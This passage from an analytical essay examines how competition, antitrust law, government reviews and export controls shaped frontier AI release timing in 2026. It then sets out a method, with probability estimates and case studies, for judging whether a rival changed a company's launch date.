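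People in the AI safety community, once Anthropic's closest allies, were criticising the company at the time of the announcement, so it had a reason besides the risk itself to appear careful. But it gave up six weeks of sales, which is a lot of money to lose for a better reputation.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

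Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives a rough count from that evening, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

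Signing the letter was easy because it committed nobody to any delay. It mattered because it showed each company that senior people at its rivals shared its worry, and such trust is one of the five factors Askell and colleagues list. Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, objected that the wording played down the danger. Mowshowitz replied that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

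In September 2026, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the companies to immediately set up a jointly negotiated pacing agreement that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They did not want to wait for the federal government, because they expected AI to advance faster than it could act.

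Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a standards body and warned that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions. Anthropic's policy describes how independent bodies could work in the short term, by reviewing each developer's safety arguments and enforcing common standards through voluntary agreement. The nuclear industry's experience suggests that such a body would also need a regulator behind it, because a developer could otherwise leave whenever the standards became expensive.

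### What competition law allows

Geoff Penington, one of the OpenAI employees who signed the letter, wrote that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust issues. The main US competition law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to release nothing for three months, a court would see that customers had fewer new products to choose from and that the companies escaped the price war of September 2026, whether their motive was safety or profit.

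Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court held that companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and it left such exceptions to Congress.

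In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A joint decision by AI developers to delay a chatbot for safety would be easier to defend than the car makers' agreement, which left the public with dirtier air. But the developers would still have to prove that the benefits outweighed the harm to customers.

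Companies have legally safer options than agreeing with each other to wait. Each can decide alone to delay a release, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and can publish its reasons. Companies can also share research on safeguards and help write technical standards. US law protects their right to lobby the government together, which is one advantage of a letter that asks Washington to act. If Congress then required every developer to wait, the companies would have no agreement to defend. The legislators' plan for an agreement among the companies is more open to challenge under competition law, which their statement doesn't mention.

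*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation in Congress. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include required risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

### A voluntary review of up to 30 days

The US government had been testing some models before release since 2024, under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

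On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers submit their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving trusted partners access. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House withdrew a version after technology executives had arrived for the signing. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. A secret government benchmark determines which models the order covers.

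According to the OpenRouter calculation, a 30-day wait would cost a company about a quarter of a model's lifetime revenue if the company were otherwise ready to sell it. In practice, the company can run its own tests during the review, so the review delays the release only by the number of days it continues after those tests finish.

The review rules remained secret after the government's deadline of 1 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that officials went through a draft on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and others, and planned to show it only to companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that rules for such an important technology should not be secret or voluntary. Keeping the rules secret may stop developers from training a model to score just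 below the threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats every company alike.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Export controls, which are rules on what may go to foreign countries and people, can also make a company wait. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, a Commerce Department directive under these rules barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company's only practical way to comply was to switch both models off for everyone. Fable 5, the public version with its cyber abilities blocked, had been on sale for three days.

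Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, working in one specific case, and could get similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such order. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also said the government should have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

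Some observers saw the order as punishment. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using them. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, pointed instead to Anthropic's own warnings. The company had called Mythos too dangerous to release and lobbied hard for the government to take AI risks seriously, so it bore some responsibility if officials overreacted. Both explanations could be true, because a government that wanted to act against Anthropic could have used those warnings as a reason.

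The Commerce Department first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to bring the restrictions back.

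The order was a poor way to slow a race, because it stopped one company while its rivals kept selling. In the profit table above, it forced Anthropic into the cell with a profit of 0. It also made voluntary reviews harder for other developers to refuse. After watching a competitor lose its best model overnight, they had a strong reason to accept a review even though the law didn't require it.

### GPT-5.6 and the rivals that don't wait

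OpenAI, the next company to launch a major model, first gave GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, at the White House's request. Altman wrote on 26 June, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." The full release came on 9 July. Later that month, Google said it had given the government early access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that such limits would undermine the strategy of winning a race against China. The main complaint, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, is that American companies could be slowed by limits that Chinese companies don't face. The US government had no say over Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, which came out a week after GPT-5.6. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that they could accept clear rules but not case-by-case decisions.

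How much of their lead American developers lose by waiting depends on how far behind foreign models are, and the evidence conflicts. Axios reported that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity in two evaluations. If so, restricting American models doesn't protect anyone from Chinese ones, and mostly delays access for customers and defenders. But AISI estimated in July that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months.

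With a gap of that size, a 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the lead. Reviewing each new model would not add to that loss, as long as the companies kept up their research while they waited, because releasing every American model 30 days late would move the whole schedule back by a month only once. The loss would grow only if the reviews became longer or the government stopped models without warning, as it did in June.

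## Judging from outside whether a rival changed a launch

When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June 2026, the public knew it was because the White House had asked. Companies rarely give such a clear reason for a launch date. Journalists, regulators and investors who suspect that a competitor influenced the timing usually have only the date, a blog post and perhaps an anonymous quotation as evidence.

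### Six steps

1. Say which decision the rival is supposed to have changed. A company decides separately whether to build a product, when to launch it, what to include and whom to admit. OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.2 in the 23 days after Gemini 3, but it could have moved the date.
2. Find out when the company learned of the rival's product. It may hear before the public does, as OpenAI reportedly did with Claude.
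3. Look for a plan that existed before then. Without one, nobody can say what the company would have done otherwise.
4. Collect the evidence and grade it by the ranking below.
5. List the other reasons the company might have had for that date, and check each one.
6. Give a verdict with a size, such as "about a week earlier", and name the record that would overturn it.

### Which evidence counts most

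Evidence that a rival changed a launch is strong if it would rarely appear when the rival had made no difference. By that standard, the common kinds of evidence rank as follows, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Why it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents and testimony made public in lawsuits | Staff wrote the documents before they knew how the launch would go, and witnesses speak under oath | Lawyers choose what to show, and witnesses have loyalties |
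| A planned date known beforehand | It shows what the company would have done without the rival | Dates also move for technical reasons |
| Several independent insiders | They are unlikely to make the same mistake separately | They may all be repeating one rumour |
| A change in what the company shipped | Missing features suggest that the date came first | Companies trim products for many reasons |
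| Two launches close together | A response would look like this | So would a coincidence |

An email from the week of the decision is better evidence than testimony given years later, when the witness knows the outcome and whom the testimony helps. A planned date can also show that a rival didn't cause the timing of a launch. Before DeepSeek released R1, Altman had said that o3-mini was about two weeks away, so the existing plan explains its launch two weeks later.

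The number of insiders matters less than whether they learned of the decision separately. If each anonymous source is wrong 30% of the time, four who saw the decision for themselves would all be wrong less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴). If all four heard about it from the same colleague, they would all be wrong 30% of the time, the same as a single source.

News coverage often relies on timing, the weakest kind of evidence. In February 2026 OpenAI released a Mac app for its coding agent, Codex, and Tech Brew (2026) wrote that it "felt like a direct shot at Claude Code", Anthropic's competing product. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out the same week, and Fortune (2026) called them "dueling releases". Both descriptions may be right, but neither model could have been trained in a week, and launches this close together are common.

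### How often launches coincide by chance

The OpenRouter data that Zhang and colleagues analysed include 30 frontier versions released over about 116 weeks. Eight were Anthropic's, and the median one came a week after a rival's release. To judge whether this timing suggests a response, we can estimate how often the median gap would be that short if the rivals' 22 releases had fallen on random dates.

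A given rival release has a 1 in 116 chance of falling in the week before a particular Anthropic release. The chance that all 22 rival releases fall outside that week is (115/116)^22, or 83%, which leaves a 17% chance that at least one falls in it by luck.

A median of one week means that at least four of Anthropic's eight releases came within a week of a rival's. Chance alone would produce 1.4 such releases on average (8 × 0.17). The probability of exactly four is 70 × 0.17^4 × 0.83^4, or about 3%, where 70 is the number of ways to choose four releases out of eight. Including the chances of five or more raises the total to 3.3%.

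The data record launches only by week. If a rival launches on a Monday and Anthropic launches on the Sunday of the following week, the data show a gap of one week, although 13 days have passed. The window may therefore be nearly two weeks wide, which would greatly change the 3.5% figure that most people would find suspicious.

| Assumption | Chance that one Anthropic release follows a rival's by luck | Average number out of eight | Chance of four or more |
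|---|---|---|---|
| One-week window | 17% | 1.4 | 3.5% |
| Two-week window | 32% | 2.5 | 23% |
| Two-week window, with all 30 releases in the later half of the period | 54% | 4.3 | 72% |

The last row is an extreme case, but launches probably did become more frequent. The number of model versions in the data rose from 40 in the first half of 2024 to 247 in the first half of 2026. However, five of the eight releases may have come within a week of a rival's, because the median of eight numbers lies midway between the fourth and the fifth. Five or more would do so by chance 0.5% of the time with the short window and 7% with the long one.

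The same releases can thus look like a pattern of responses or like nothing unusual, depending on how their dates are rounded. A repeat of the test should use exact days. Even a convincing result would show only that Anthropic tends to follow its rivals, not which launches it moved. The same result could also appear if all the companies were aiming for the same season.

The calculation also gives reason for caution about single launches. If every developer's releases were as likely as Anthropic's to fall close to a rival's by chance, between five and ten of the 30 would look like responses, and those are the ones that make headlines. If an investor thinks it equally likely that a rival did or did not affect a launch, learning that the rival's launch came less than two weeks from it raises the probability only from 50% to 76% (1 ÷ 1.32), even if real responses always come that quickly, because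 unrelated launches would be that close 32% of the time. If companies bring a planned date forward for reasons of their own one time in ten, evidence of such a change would by itself raise the probability from 50% to 91%.

Choosing the time window after seeing the dates makes a coincidence look even more meaningful. The same problem arises with share prices. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, notes that DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 but that prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January. An investor who looked only at the release day would have missed the movement, but searching a whole month for a large fall will usually turn one up. Taboga admits that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary and doesn't claim that the releases caused the falls. A journalist comparing launches should decide what counts as "close" before looking up the dates.

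### Other reasons for a date

Public events are the easiest alternative explanation to check, because organisers announce them months ahead. Codex and the two February models came out in the week before the Super Bowl, for which Anthropic had bought advertisements. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, the day Alphabet announced that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Each event gave the company a reason to want attention that week, but a rival could still have influenced the launch. An event can also point to a rival's influence, as when OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's conference.

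Usage limits and prices reflect new chips and spare capacity. If a company raises its usage limits on launch day, opens a new data centre a few weeks before, or releases a cheaper model, it may have chosen the date because it then had enough computing capacity.

Fundraising was an obvious alternative explanation for launch timing in 2026. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially to sell shares, and OpenAI followed a week later, according to Daily Sabah. OpenAI had told some investors it was aiming for a sale as early as September. Anthropic released Fable 5 eight days after its announcement, and OpenAI released Astra in September. A company about to sell shares wants to show a strong product whether or not a rival has just launched one. Competition may also have affected the filings, but an outsider can't tell from the one-week gap whether OpenAI was responding to Anthropic.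 The same is true of a one-week gap between model launches.

Legal deadlines and government reviews can delay a launch or set its earliest date. Regulators usually know about these, while journalists may learn of them only later. As with any other reason for a launch date, the test is whether the deadline or review would have led to the same date without the rival. If so, the rival did not change the date, even if everyone involved was thinking about it.

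### What lawsuits have disclosed

The best court evidence of how a rival influenced an AI decision concerns an investment. In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models had made him "very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal with OpenAI, and Microsoft invested $1 billion the next month. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's search case against Google. It names the rival, predates the decision and went to the people who made it. A similar email about a launch date would settle most arguments about whether a rival had changed that launch.

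Two former OpenAI directors testified about the launch of ChatGPT in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Helen Toner said OpenAI routinely left its board uninformed about major developments, including that launch, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner gave the same account of the board.

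If OpenAI routinely kept its directors uninformed, as Toner testified, we would expect them not to know about ChatGPT whether or not the launch was rushed. The testimony is therefore weak evidence about why OpenAI launched on 30 November, though it is good evidence about how the company was run.

Musk was trying to prove that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so neither side needed to establish why ChatGPT came out when it did. The jury sided with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the trial also brought out text messages, emails and the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. A journal kept at the time could show when a decision was made.

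Courts can also unseal messages long after a launch. In September 2026, a court filing revealed that OpenAI and Microsoft employees had privately warned that their products could replace journalism, according to *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* (Katz, 2026). Those messages concern publishers, but a lawsuit claiming that a company had rushed a product past its safety tests would make the launch date a central issue, and lawyers would then ask for the launch schedules.

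Statements to investors fall somewhere between court evidence and interviews in reliability. Nobody cross-examines the executives, but securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. This gives some weight to what Anthropic's founders told investors about delaying again, but their statement was about the future and doesn't prove why they waited in 2022.

### Checking the reason given for a gate

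Companies often give a reason for limiting access, and an outsider can check parts of it.

| Stated reason | What an outsider can check | What only the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Too little computing capacity | Whether replies slow down at busy times, and whether the gate opens after new chips or a cheaper model arrive | How much capacity it kept for other products |
| Safety work | Whether harmful requests that worked in the preview fail after the opening | When it finished the safeguards |
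| Feedback from testers | Whether release notes list faults fixed during the preview | What testers reported and the company ignored |
| A head start for defenders | Whether the chosen partners published fixes before the public release | Which flaws remained |
| Legal limits | Which rule applies, and whether competitors offer a similar product in the same countries | The legal advice it received |

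Of the reasons a company might give for a launch decision, limited capacity is the easiest to check, provided the company states it in advance. OpenAI said it would release Dots widely only after a breakthrough in efficiency, and it did so after a cheaper model met that condition. Google gave no reason for removing the stronger models from free accounts, so outsiders had no explanation to test.

Checking whether safety work explains a launch date takes preparation. A journalist can save a hundred requests and their results during the preview, including some requests that the product should refuse, and run them again on the day it opens to everyone. If the results are the same, the company may have improved something else, but the safeguards that these requests test didn't determine the date. Even a real improvement may not explain the timing. A company that finished its new filters in August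 but didn't open the product until late September had some other reason to wait.

### ChatGPT, November 2022

The strongest evidence that a rival changed a launch comes from four people who told Reuters about Altman's order to fast-track a chatbot, in a story that Daily Sabah also ran as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026). These four may include employees who spoke to The New York Times in 2023, so the two reports count for less than two separate confirmations. The opposing evidence comes from two named employees, who recalled a debate about polish and a belief in early release.

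Both accounts could be honest. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, complained in her testimony of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", so colleagues may have heard different reasons for the same decision. The date could also have an innocent explanation. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, was meeting in New Orleans that week, which was a convenient time to release what OpenAI called a research preview, though this doesn't explain an order to speed up.

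Anthropic's chatbot probably did bring ChatGPT's launch forward, but it is unknown by how much. It could be anything from days to the three and a half months until GPT-4's release. A dated launch plan from October 2022 or Altman's messages to staff from mid-November would settle the question.

### DALL-E 2, September 2022

OpenAI ended the waitlist for DALL-E 2 on 28 September, 37 days after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. The case that a rival influenced this decision rests on timing and motive, since no insider's account or leaked schedule supports it here. OpenAI had already promised on 20 July, a month before Stable Diffusion's release, to invite a million people, which weakens part of the case. Midjourney had opened its generator by then, but it could hardly have prompted the filters and charging system that OpenAI introduced that week.

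OpenAI also had more than 1.5 million people using DALL-E by the end of September, 70 days after that promise. That was well past the promised million, so the waitlist may have been nearly empty. Ending it would then have been a much smaller decision than if many people had still been waiting.

So Stable Diffusion did not cause OpenAI to widen access. It probably hastened the last step, but this is the least certain of the three verdicts because only the bottom two rows of the ranking support it. It would help to know how long the waitlist was on 27 September and when OpenAI finished the safety improvements that it credited for the change. If hundreds of thousands of people were still waiting and the improvements dated from July, the case for a rival's influence would be much stronger.

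### GPT-5.2, December 2025

In this case there is evidence of a planned date, because The Verge reported that OpenAI had originally meant to launch later in December. In his "code red" memo of 1 December, Altman already promised a new model for the following week. If OpenAI changed its schedule, it had evidently done so by then, less than two weeks after Google released Gemini 3.

When the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo denied a link to the code red, one of her arguments was "We don't turn around these models in just a week", according to Kahn. This rebuts the claim that OpenAI built the model in response to the code red, but few people were claiming that. One other possible explanation for the date is that OpenAI wanted the launch to coincide with its announcement of Disney's $1 billion investment on 11 December. This could account for a shift of two days but not for a move from late December.

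Google's release of Gemini 3 on 18 November very probably led OpenAI to launch GPT-5.2 earlier, by less than three weeks, but had no part in the decision to build it. This conclusion would change if OpenAI had already changed its schedule before that date. Besides OpenAI, the companies that tested GPT-5.2 before its launch, including Harvey, Notion, Box, Shopify and Zoom, could have evidence of this. Companies preparing to put a new model into their products normally ask when it will be available, so a regulator could ask these customers for emails that might show the original date.
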